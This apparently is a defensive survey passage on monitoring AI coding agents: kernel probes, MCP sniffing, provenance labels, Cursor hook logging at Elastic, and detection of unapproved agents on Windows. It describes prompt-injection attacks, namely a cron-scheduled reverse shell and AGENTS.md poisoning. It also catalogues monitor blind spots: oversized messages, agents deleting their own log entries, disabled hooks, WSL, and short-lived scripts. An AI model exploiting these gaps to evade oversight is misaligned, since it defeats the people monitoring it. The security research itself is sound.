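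Programs written in Rust often use the encryption library rustls instead of OpenSSL. In *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, Sivko (2026) explains why probes for OpenSSL don't work with rustls. OpenSSL reads from the network and decrypts the message in a single call, so a monitor can easily match the text to its connection. With rustls, the program reads the encrypted bytes first and gets the text in a later step, so the monitor has to record the last connection the thread read from and attach the text to it. Function names also vary between compiler versions, so Sivko's tool searches for fragments of them, such as "rustls" and "Reader".

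### Local MCP messages

MCP messages sent over stdio stay on the machine, but they pass through its kernel unencrypted. MCPSpy, a free tool by Ilgayev (2025), in *MCPSpy*, attaches to the kernel functions for reading and writing and keeps data that looks like an MCP message. For the history lookup in the build example, it would produce a record like this:

```
{"transport_type": "stdio",
 "stdio_transport": {"from_pid": 4080, "from_comm": "agent",
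                     "to_pid": 4055, "to_comm": "python"},
 "type": "request", "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_last_pass",
            "arguments": {"test": "test_checkout"}}}
```

MCPSpy's record includes the processes at both ends, which neither an LLM gateway nor a decrypting proxy can supply. Unlike CrowdStrike's MCP proxy, MCPSpy also covers servers that the security team doesn't know about. If an agent's script looked up 2,000 builds over stdio, MCPSpy could record every lookup.

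MCPSpy ignores messages larger than 16 KB. A tool that returns a long log could easily exceed this limit, and an attacker could pad a request to get past the monitor. MCPSpy runs only on Linux and needs root privileges, which give full control of the machine. Its first version covered only stdio, but later versions also read MCP messages sent over HTTPS, using the same encryption functions as AgentSight.

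### Labels that outlast the agent

AgentSight discards events from processes that the agent didn't start, so it can miss a delayed attack. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour with cron, the standard Linux program for running commands at set times. The agent then exits, and an hour later cron starts the script, which opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. AgentSight can miss this because cron is not a descendant of the agent and an hour's delay is far outside a half-second window.

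AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented at a workshop in autumn 2026, gives each new prompt to the model a number and uses it as a label. The kernel passes the label on whenever a labelled process starts another process, writes a file or uses a network connection. In the cron attack, it would spread like this, with 41 as an invented label:

| Time | Event | What carries label 41 afterwards |
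|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the attacker's request to the model | The agent's thread |
| 10:00:04 | The agent starts a shell | The shell |
| 10:00:05 | The shell writes the script and the cron entry | Both files |
| 10:00:20 | The agent exits | Both files |
| 11:00:00 | Cron opens the entry and starts the script | Cron and the new shell |
| 11:00:01 | The new shell connects to the attacker | The connection |

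An analyst who notices the connection can search for label 41 to find the request that led to it. AgentLoupe doesn't rely on timing or matching words to link the two, because every event already has its label when it leaves the kernel.

The same mechanism can label too much. Cron runs as long as the machine is on, so once it has label 41, harmless jobs it starts later might inherit the label. AgentLoupe has several rules to limit this. Each new prompt gets a fresh label, with a note of any earlier label that influenced it. An older label can't replace a newer one, and labels from one session can't overwrite those of another. Users can also make labels expire or exclude certain files. But an expiry time short enough to keep the label off cron's later harmless jobs could also erase the evidence of a job scheduled for next month.

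Bao and colleagues ran the cron attack and a second one in which an agent poisoned the instructions for a later session. Many coding agents read a project's standing instructions from a file called `AGENTS.md`. In the first session, the agent added an instruction to this file for future agents to answer normal queries by running a command that prints "hacked". In a separate session, an agent loaded the file and ran the command after an ordinary request.

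| | Cron attack | Poisoned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 165 | 126 |
| Exchanges with the model | 5 | 5 |
| What carried the label | The script and the cron entry | `AGENTS.md` |
| Analyst model's threat level | 5 | 5 |
| Analyst model's confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In both cases, AgentLoupe linked the final action to the exchange that caused it. The confidence scores are a language model's own estimates, so they don't mean that the analysis is right 95% or 90% of the time. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have failed in both cases. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

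The AgentLoupe paper also doesn't measure how often the tool attaches a label wrongly or loses one. Two successful traces show that the method can work, but an investigator would want to know how many unrelated events a search for label 41 returns. Developers routinely have agents write files that many other programs later open, so this number could be large.

### What the labels cost

Bao and colleagues timed Claude Code with no monitor, with AgentSight, with AgentLoupe, and with a version of AgentLoupe that doesn't spread labels, using five runs for each. The first column of figures below comes from Zheng and colleagues' original tests, which used similar tasks on a different machine.

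| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, repeat test | AgentLoupe without spreading | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's overhead was 4.5% to 8.0%. Compiling shows most clearly how much the labels slow the system, because it involves many files and processes and little waiting for the model. Spreading the labels accounted for practically all of the slowdown in that task. The other two tasks depend more on the model's speed and on how many rounds the agent takes, so small differences between those figures are not very informative.

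A simpler design can add less overhead. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks files and processes that an agent has influenced, without reading any prompts. An analyst can use the mark to trace activity back to the agent's processes, but not to a particular exchange with the model. Overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% in a test that repeated process starts, file operations and renames 1,000 times. In a scripted scenario, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. Both versions of Agent-Warden traced the file correctly in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of processor.

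Cui and colleagues describe several limits of their monitor. It doesn't record files changed through memory mapping, where a program edits a file as if it were ordinary memory. It also misses operations through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. File marks disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear sooner if the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF's in-memory tables, so a restart between the agent's session and the cron job would probably erase them too.

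### Elastic's hooks in Cursor

Elastic, a search and security software company, has used hooks on a much larger scale. It gave hundreds of developers coding agents, then found that it had no record of what the agents did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how it added logging to Cursor in May 2026.

Elastic set Cursor to run a script at 13 points in its loop, for example before a shell command, after a file edit or when a subagent starts. Cursor passes the script a description of the event and, at some of these points, waits for permission to continue. The script, which is about 280 lines long, always gives permission before writing a log entry, so that a logging fault can't hold up a developer. The sensor already on each machine sends the entries to Elastic's database.

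| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `user`, `email`, `host` | When the event happened, whose account it was and on which machine |
| `agent`, `ide` | The product, and whether it ran in the editor, on the command line or remotely |
| `model`, `session_id` | The model in use and the session |
| `hook_event_name` | The point in the loop, such as `beforeShellExecution` |
| `tool_name`, `command` | The tool and, for the shell, the full command |
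| `file_path`, `mcp_server` | The file or MCP server involved, if any |
| `duration`, `final_status` | How long the action took and how it ended, where Cursor supplies this |
| `raw` | Cursor's original description of the event |

The first version of the script stored only the user's identity and the `raw` field. Cursor puts a command in different places for different events, which made searches so awkward that Elastic copied the important values into fields of their own. An analyst can now look for access to files that often contain passwords or keys with a short query like this one, adapted from Elastic's:

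```
FROM logs-ai_hooks-*
| WHERE ai_hooks.file_path RLIKE ".*\\.(env|pem)"
| STATS events = COUNT(*)
    BY ai_hooks.host, ai_hooks.user, ai_hooks.file_path
| SORT events DESC
```

The `WHERE` line keeps events that involve a file ending in `.env` or `.pem`. The next step counts them for each combination of user, machine and file, and the last sorts the counts from largest to smallest. Most results will be harmless, because agents often read `.env` files for connection settings. Elastic suggests learning what is normal for each machine. On a machine that usually has four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project folder would deserve attention.

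The query can miss files that the agent reads through the shell. If the agent runs `cat .env`, the file's name is in `command` and `file_path` is empty, so an analyst has to search both fields. Neither would contain the name if the agent ran a Python script that opened the file itself.

### What the Cursor logs contained

In about two months, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of tool calls must be lower, despite the article's title, because one shell command can produce three events. Elastic's script runs before the command, after it, and again after any successful tool call.

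File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised Elastic's staff. The command-line version of Cursor produced nearly a fifth of the events, more than the number of installations had suggested. The logs also listed over 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic had previously relied on employees remembering to mention the servers they used. Elastic doesn't report whether the logs exposed any attacks.

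Elastic told its employees that the script records commands and file names but not file contents, prompts or the model's replies. Only a small team can search the logs in full. However, each entry keeps Cursor's original description of the event, which for a completed tool call includes the tool's output, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. Unless Elastic's script removes the output, the log could include file contents. The recorded commands can also contain passwords.

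The lack of prompts is partly Elastic's choice. Cursor now offers hooks for the user's prompt, the model's reply and its reasoning, but Elastic's configuration doesn't use them. Adding them would help an investigator work out why an agent read a key file, but the log would then record what employees write to the agent as well as the agent's actions.

### The gap between a command and its effects

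A hook records the order that the agent program is about to carry out, or the result it received, but little of what happens in between. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) gives a clear example. Prempti is a hook-based monitor from the developers of Falco, an open-source security tool that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts. If an agent writes a malicious program in C and runs it, the hook records two commands:

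```
gcc main.c -o main
./main
```

The first compiles the program and the second starts it. A hook on file edits may also have recorded the source code, but these two lines don't show which files the program opens or where it sends them. A kernel monitor could record both. CNCF recommends Falco's own kernel monitoring for this purpose and says Prempti is meant to supplement a sandbox, not replace it.

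Sysdig's figure of about seven processes per logged action illustrates the gap, but Help Net Security reports it without describing the sample or method. The ratio must vary widely with the work, since an agent program can read a file without starting a process, while a large build can start thousands. Elastic found that reads are far more common than shell commands, which suggests that a few commands that each start many processes could account for most of the processes Sysdig counted.

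Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's technology chief, proposes treating a disagreement between an agent's report and its observed actions as a sign of an attack. This would work for the clock tool in ShieldNet's tests, where a hook would have recorded a request for the time and a kernel monitor would have recorded the tool's process contacting network equipment. But nearly every command has effects that its text doesn't mention. A monitor that raised an alarm at each one would be useless, so someone has to decide which effects are normal for each tool.

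As Wong and Chen point out, neither kind of monitor can record what a tool does on a remote MCP server.

### Trusting the record

| | Hooks | Kernel probes |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the record | The agent program | The kernel and the encryption library |
| Typical blind spot | What a started program does | Kernel operations or encryption code without a probe |
| Where they work | Wherever the product supports them | Mainly Linux, with root privileges |
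| Who can disable them | Often the developer | Someone with root privileges |
| Can they block an action? | Yes | AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden only record |

Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove its hooks or edit the script. On a Mac, the developer also owns the log file, so an agent running under the developer's account could change or delete its own entries before the sensor sends them.

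Kernel probes are harder for an agent to interfere with because it would first need root privileges. But their records also need protection. By default, AgentSight saves a recording in the folder where the user started it. If that is the agent's project folder, the agent may be able to delete the file.

Some products protect their hooks better than others. GitHub's *Hooks reference* describes policy hooks for Copilot that administrators install with elevated privileges. Ordinary users can't change them, and the setting that turns off all other hooks doesn't affect them. A developer with administrator rights on the machine could presumably still remove them.

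Hooks can also fail without anyone interfering. In August 2026, a developer reported on Cursor's forum, in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, that an agent on Windows had read files that a hook should have blocked. The hook had run, but Cursor had put an invisible character at the start of the data, so the developer's script couldn't parse it and allowed the action. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and suggested removing the character before parsing the data.

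By default, Cursor also continues if a hook crashes. Administrators can choose to block the action instead, which is safer when a hook enforces a rule against reading keys, but a broken script can then stop people working. Hooks don't run during the early, read-only turns of some of Cursor's cloud agents. When Elastic introduced its hooks, its management software reported success on every machine, but no data arrived until employees restarted Cursor. According to Cursor's documentation, the program now reloads its hook settings automatically.

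The Linux monitors described here can't replace hooks on a company's Macs and Windows laptops. Wong and Chen tested a more portable method, which checks at intervals which processes are running. It detected a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every half second. It also made test programs that start many processes and write many files take 62% to 409% longer. These results come from an early version of one tool, but any monitor that relies on periodic checks will miss some short commands.

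Elastic's central configuration for Linux reaches only people who log in to Cursor through the company's account, so an employee with a personal account doesn't appear in those logs. If a machine stays in use but its hook events stop, someone may have removed the hooks. Elastic recommends comparing the logs with a separate inventory of installed AI tools, because a drop in events can't reveal an agent that never had hooks.

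## How Agent Detector finds unapproved agents on Windows computers

Hooks record only the agents that someone has configured to report their actions. If an employee installs another agent or writes a short script that calls a model and runs commands, it won't appear in the hook logs. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find such programs on Windows computers. It runs every hour and checks information Windows already keeps, such as lists of running processes and open connections. It doesn't read prompts or conversations, and it doesn't block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy and logs that the user accepted it.

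### Linking a connection to a process

Agent Detector's main rule requires that a process be communicating with a language model and that it have started a shell or interpreter, directly or through one other process. A chat program normally meets only the first condition, and a build tool only the second.

Windows keeps a table of open connections that gives the remote address and the number of the process that owns each one. This is how Agent Detector identified one of the test agents, a short Python script (the exact address is invented):

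| Source | Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Connection table | Process 15656 is connected to 160.79.104.10 | Which process owns the connection |
| Catalog | Anthropic's API uses 160.79.104.0 to 160.79.105.255 | The process is talking to a model service |
| Process table | Process 15656 is `python.exe` and has started `cmd.exe` | The process can run commands |

The catalog has 184 entries for services, and each entry may be a host name, a pattern or an address range. Fifty are for model providers, and the rest include aggregators, code editors, seven known relays and companies that host open models. Agent Detector ignores connections from web browsers because a company's web proxy can already control those.

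The catalog also has signatures for 39 tools, based on details such as file names, installation folders and editor extensions. Agent Detector can use these to find a known product that isn't running. On the test computer, Claude Code left program files, an editor extension, settings and a history folder, as well as a connection and a shell. The Python script left only a connection and a shell.

The catalog needs constant maintenance. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. Another listed a settings folder as evidence of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. The Copilot software built into an editor had started to use the same folder, so Agent Detector reported leftovers of a program that wasn't installed.

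The central rule only approximates what an agent is. It misses an agent that edits files or sends web requests from within its own process, because that agent starts no shell. It could also wrongly flag a code editor with a chat panel and a terminal, because the editor could meet both conditions even if a person typed every command.

### The behavioural-twin argument

The catalog would be unnecessary if agents behaved differently enough from other software. Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone can't separate them. They describe a running program *p* as a pair,

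*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)),

where *β*(*p*) is its behaviour and *ι*(*p*) its identity. Behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Identity consists of names and addresses, such as the program's publisher or the service it contacts.

Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

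Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and it is certainly true, but its importance depends on how many real programs are twins. They created their twins artificially, by taking a script that contacted Anthropic every five seconds and ran commands, and replacing Anthropic's address with that of the package registry PyPI. A real agent receives a streamed reply and often starts a command as soon as the reply ends. Canale and Soulis concede that these features might separate real agents from real automation. Both count as behaviour under their definition, so an agent and a build tool that differ in them aren't twins, and the argument doesn't apply to that pair.

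Nobody has yet shown that such a detector would work. Li and colleagues found that bursts of traffic appear near the start of each step in an agent's work, which suggests a rhythm to detect, but they recorded no ordinary automation for comparison. The tests of Agent Detector can't settle the question either, because its synthetic agents use an invalid key and the model service returns an error instead of a streamed reply. A useful test would compare real agents with real automation on the same machines.

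### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. The agents used several programming languages and model services, and one used a local server that imitated a model. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running alone. The harmless workloads were three programs that behaved like agents, five ordinary developer tasks and a script that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

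In each trial, the researchers started a program, waited eight seconds and observed it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period. For comparison, they ran a detector that recognises only the names of known programs, and two behavioural rules. One rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has a connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell among its descendants. The other applies the same test to any program. They repeated everything five times and counted the result that occurred in most runs:

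| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`, which downloads a package and runs its installation script. They missed the agent with the local server and another that controlled a browser without starting a shell. Among the laptop's own programs, the broader rule also flagged the editor VS Code and Windows Explorer. Employees would soon stop trusting an alert that interrupted them whenever they installed a package or used an editor.

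Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis tested it on the same programs that had exposed faults in earlier versions. One version had wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next had missed the four agents whose providers use shared delivery networks. After they fixed both faults, the new version still found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

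The test's scoring is also generous for some findings. Agent Detector found one agent only by its connection to Anthropic, and it made the same finding about a script that called a model but had no tools. The test does show that checking which service a program contacts can separate agents from twins that simple behavioural rules confuse with them. But it included only nine harmless workloads, so zero false alarms is statistically compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about one in three, and the result can't be used to predict how many false alarms a company would get.

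### Why attribution lasts only minutes

Anthropic publishes an address range that only its API uses, so Agent Detector can recognize a connection to that API by its address for as long as the connection is open. Many other providers use shared delivery networks, so for them Agent Detector has to find out which domain name the computer looked up before it connected.

Agent Detector searches the Windows DNS cache, which stores recent answers to domain name lookups. If the cache shows that `api.openai.com` has a certain IP address, a connection to that address probably goes to OpenAI. But Windows discards each answer when it expires, which happened within one minute for OpenAI and within five for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look up the name again, so Agent Detector may find the connection after the cache entry that would identify it has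 expired.

Canale and Soulis measured this with agents that each held a single connection open for six minutes. They tested the four providers three times each and scanned every 15 seconds. Agent Detector identified the service in 168 of the 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. In the three OpenAI trials, it could identify the service for 55 seconds in one, for 10 seconds in another, and not at all in the third.

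In normal use, Agent Detector scans once an hour. Suppose an agent starts at a random time and holds one connection for an hour, and no other program looks up the same service. The scan has about a 1 in 12 chance of running before the answer to the agent's lookup expires if the answer lasts five minutes, and a 1 in 60 chance if it lasts one minute. Agents that open new connections are easier to identify because they usually repeat the lookup. When the test agents closed their connections after each call, Agent Detector identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found them connected.

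The cache can also mislead the detector, because it holds lookups from across the whole computer. If an employee's browser has just looked up a model service, a harmless program connected to another site at the same address may appear to be connected to the model service. None of the nine harmless workloads caused this error, but few of them used the same delivery networks as model services. Programs that look up names without using Windows' own lookup service leave nothing in the cache.

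### Agents that a scan can miss

Canale and Soulis also tested an agent that worked intermittently. It called Anthropic every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later and started a new, short-lived shell for each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported it in 15 scans, or 38%, because the connection was closed during most of the others. Only 4 scans found both the connection and a shell.

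If *q* is the chance that one scan finds the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* independent scans does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.375, three hourly scans in an afternoon would find the agent about 76% of the time. If the connection goes through a shared delivery network, Agent Detector treats it as weak evidence and must also find an open shell. This lowers *q* to 0.1 (4 of the 40 scans) and the chance of finding the agent that afternoon to 27%. These figures apply only to this artificial agent, because nobody has measured how much of the time real agents keep a connection or a shell open.

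An hourly scan will almost always miss a script that runs for five seconds, because the chance that a scan happens during those seconds is 1 in 720. Windows may keep a record that `python.exe` ran, but that record doesn't show that the script used a model.

More frequent scans would help and would use few resources. One scan took 154 milliseconds and used 22 MB of memory, so scanning every five minutes would take less than two minutes of processor time a day. But scans at that interval would probably still miss most scripts that run for only five seconds.

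### The case against network discovery

Canale and Soulis give four reasons to look for agents on the device instead of on the network. The first is that a network sensor can't identify the process behind a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider look alike. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) explains that many programs can share a TLS fingerprint, so a fingerprint rarely shows which program made the connection. A company can partly solve this problem by giving each approved application its own key and decrypting the traffic to check the key.

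The second reason is that employees often use their laptops away from the office, which rules out a sensor that covers only the office network. This objection is weaker for products such as Cloudflare's, whose client software sends a laptop's traffic through the company's proxy from anywhere. But that client has to be installed on the laptop, so the company needs control of the device in either case.

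The third reason is that a model running on the same machine as the agent creates no external network traffic. Agent Detector can find a local model only if it uses a typical port or loads a software module with a familiar name.

Encryption limits what a network sensor can read, and Encrypted Client Hello now hides even the server's name from sensors that don't decrypt traffic. Agent Detector reads the name from the DNS cache instead, which works until the entry expires.

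Network discovery can detect services that are not on a known list, an advantage that Canale and Soulis's four points leave out. In one of their tests, an agent used a relay whose address was in neither the catalog of services nor the computer's settings, and Agent Detector missed it. A decrypting proxy could have recognised the relay from the format of the messages. Agent Detector never reads messages, which protects employees' privacy but makes it depend on its catalog.

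Uber uses a device-level sensor that does read them. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it collects the sessions that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save on disk, including prompts, the model's reasoning and MCP calls. The sensor also runs every hour, takes 0.182 seconds and has covered more than 7,200 machines. Because it reads saved sessions, it should be able to record one that began and ended between two runs, but not one from a home-made script that saves nothing in a format the sensor can read.

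ADR, the system at Uber, then has language models examine the sessions for attacks. In a test, it detected 67% of 42 malicious tasks and flagged none of 260 harmless ones. That result doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day across Uber's more than 10,000 daily sessions.

ADR's developers also considered a gateway but rejected it. They objected, fairly, that it would miss context such as the software installed on the machine. They also objected that it would require changes to the agents, but many agents need only a new address in their settings. Their third objection, that a gateway wouldn't work with streamed replies, is too broad. A gateway can pass on each piece of a reply as it arrives and log the whole reply afterwards, although by then it can no longer block a harmful command.

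### Where the device sensor has no view

WSL 2, a Windows feature, runs Linux programs inside a virtual machine with its own processes and connections. Windows doesn't list those processes and connections in the tables that Agent Detector reads. Canale and Soulis ran an agent in WSL 2, and both Agent Detector and the behavioural rules missed it. The same problem affects agents in other virtual machines and in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and isolate it from the rest of the system. Developers use all of these for ordinary work, so an agent running in one hasn't necessarily been put there to avoid detection.

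The following table compares how far Agent Detector and a sensor on the office network can cover an agent that uses a remote model:

| Where the agent runs | Agent Detector | Office network sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Company Windows laptop, in the office | Process, user and service, if a scan comes in time | The connection, but not the process |
| The same laptop, at home | The same as in the office | Nothing, unless the laptop's traffic returns to the office |
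| WSL 2, a virtual machine or a container, in the office | Nothing from inside it | The connection |
| Personal laptop, on the office network | Nothing | The connection |
| Personal laptop, at home | Nothing | Nothing |
| A provider's cloud | Nothing | At most, the employee's visits to the provider |

Machines without the sensor are the largest of these gaps, because the company may not know that they exist. Agent Detector writes a summary after each scan, so a company can investigate when a machine stops sending them, but this doesn't help with a machine that never had the program. If an employee copies source code to a personal laptop and runs an agent on the laptop at home, neither sensor records any evidence. The company can limit such use only indirectly, for example by blocking logins to its code repository from unmanaged devices.

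Agent Detector currently works only on Windows, so it also misses agents on a company's Macs and Linux machines. A user with administrator rights can turn off the scheduled scan, and a scan run with a standard user's rights can't inspect other users' processes. Canale and Soulis therefore intend the scan to run with full system rights, but they didn't test that exact setup.

### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

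Microsoft has added a similar function to its security products. Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that companies would be able to find local agents on Windows, starting with OpenClaw, an agent that employees can run on their own machines. Administrators could also use Microsoft's Shadow AI page to block the usual ways of running OpenClaw, though the new policy could take up to eight hours to apply. A month later, Shteinberg (2026) reported in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that the function supported more than 20 agents.

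Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders is a single entry. The inventory can also include the MCP servers that an agent is set up to use. Microsoft says the inventory shows whether an agent acts without asking for approval, but that discovery doesn't itself raise alerts. For Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, Shteinberg describes a separate protection that can block malicious actions as they happen.

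Microsoft's Defender identifies an agent when the agent's process runs, so it doesn't depend on an hourly scan. But it looks for named products and would not list a home-made Python agent. Agent Detector can find such an agent if it scans while the agent is running. Defender also covers only devices that a company has enrolled in it, so it doesn't find agents on unmanaged machines.

According to Microsoft's guidance, its scans run silently, while Agent Detector shows users what it found. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly findings, even without prompts, can add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. In France, employers must tell employees about such monitoring in advance.

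### Continuous logging

A continuous log could catch the short-lived agents that a scan misses. Sysmon, a monitoring tool that is now an optional part of Windows 11, records events as they occur. An agent that ran for five seconds might leave these records, with invented values:

| Time | Sysmon event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.2 | 1, process created | `python.exe` starts as process 7120 |
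| 14:03:10.9 | 22, DNS query | Process 7120 looks up `api.openai.com` |
| 14:03:11.0 | 3, network connection | Process 7120 connects to the address |
| 14:03:13.4 | 1, process created | Process 7120 starts `cmd.exe` |
| 14:03:15.2 | 5, process ended | Process 7120 exits |

An analyst could find this agent days later, even after the DNS cache entry has expired, because the log keeps both the domain name and the process that looked it up. Canale and Soulis suggest applying their central rule to a continuous record by searching for a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. They haven't tested this.

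Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains that the network connection event is off by default because of the volume of data it produces. The suggested rule can work without this event, since the logged DNS query already identifies the service and the process. The rule would miss an agent that uses its own method to look up names, or a running agent that made its only lookup before logging began. It also relies on a list of model services, so it would miss a relay that isn't on the list.

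Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* notes that Sysmon doesn't analyse the events it records. A company has to collect the logs, write the rule and investigate the results. Shteinberg describes a similar option for Defender customers, who can search its inventory of agents together with records of processes and connections. Agent Detector would still be useful alongside either log, because it also finds agents that someone has installed but not yet run.
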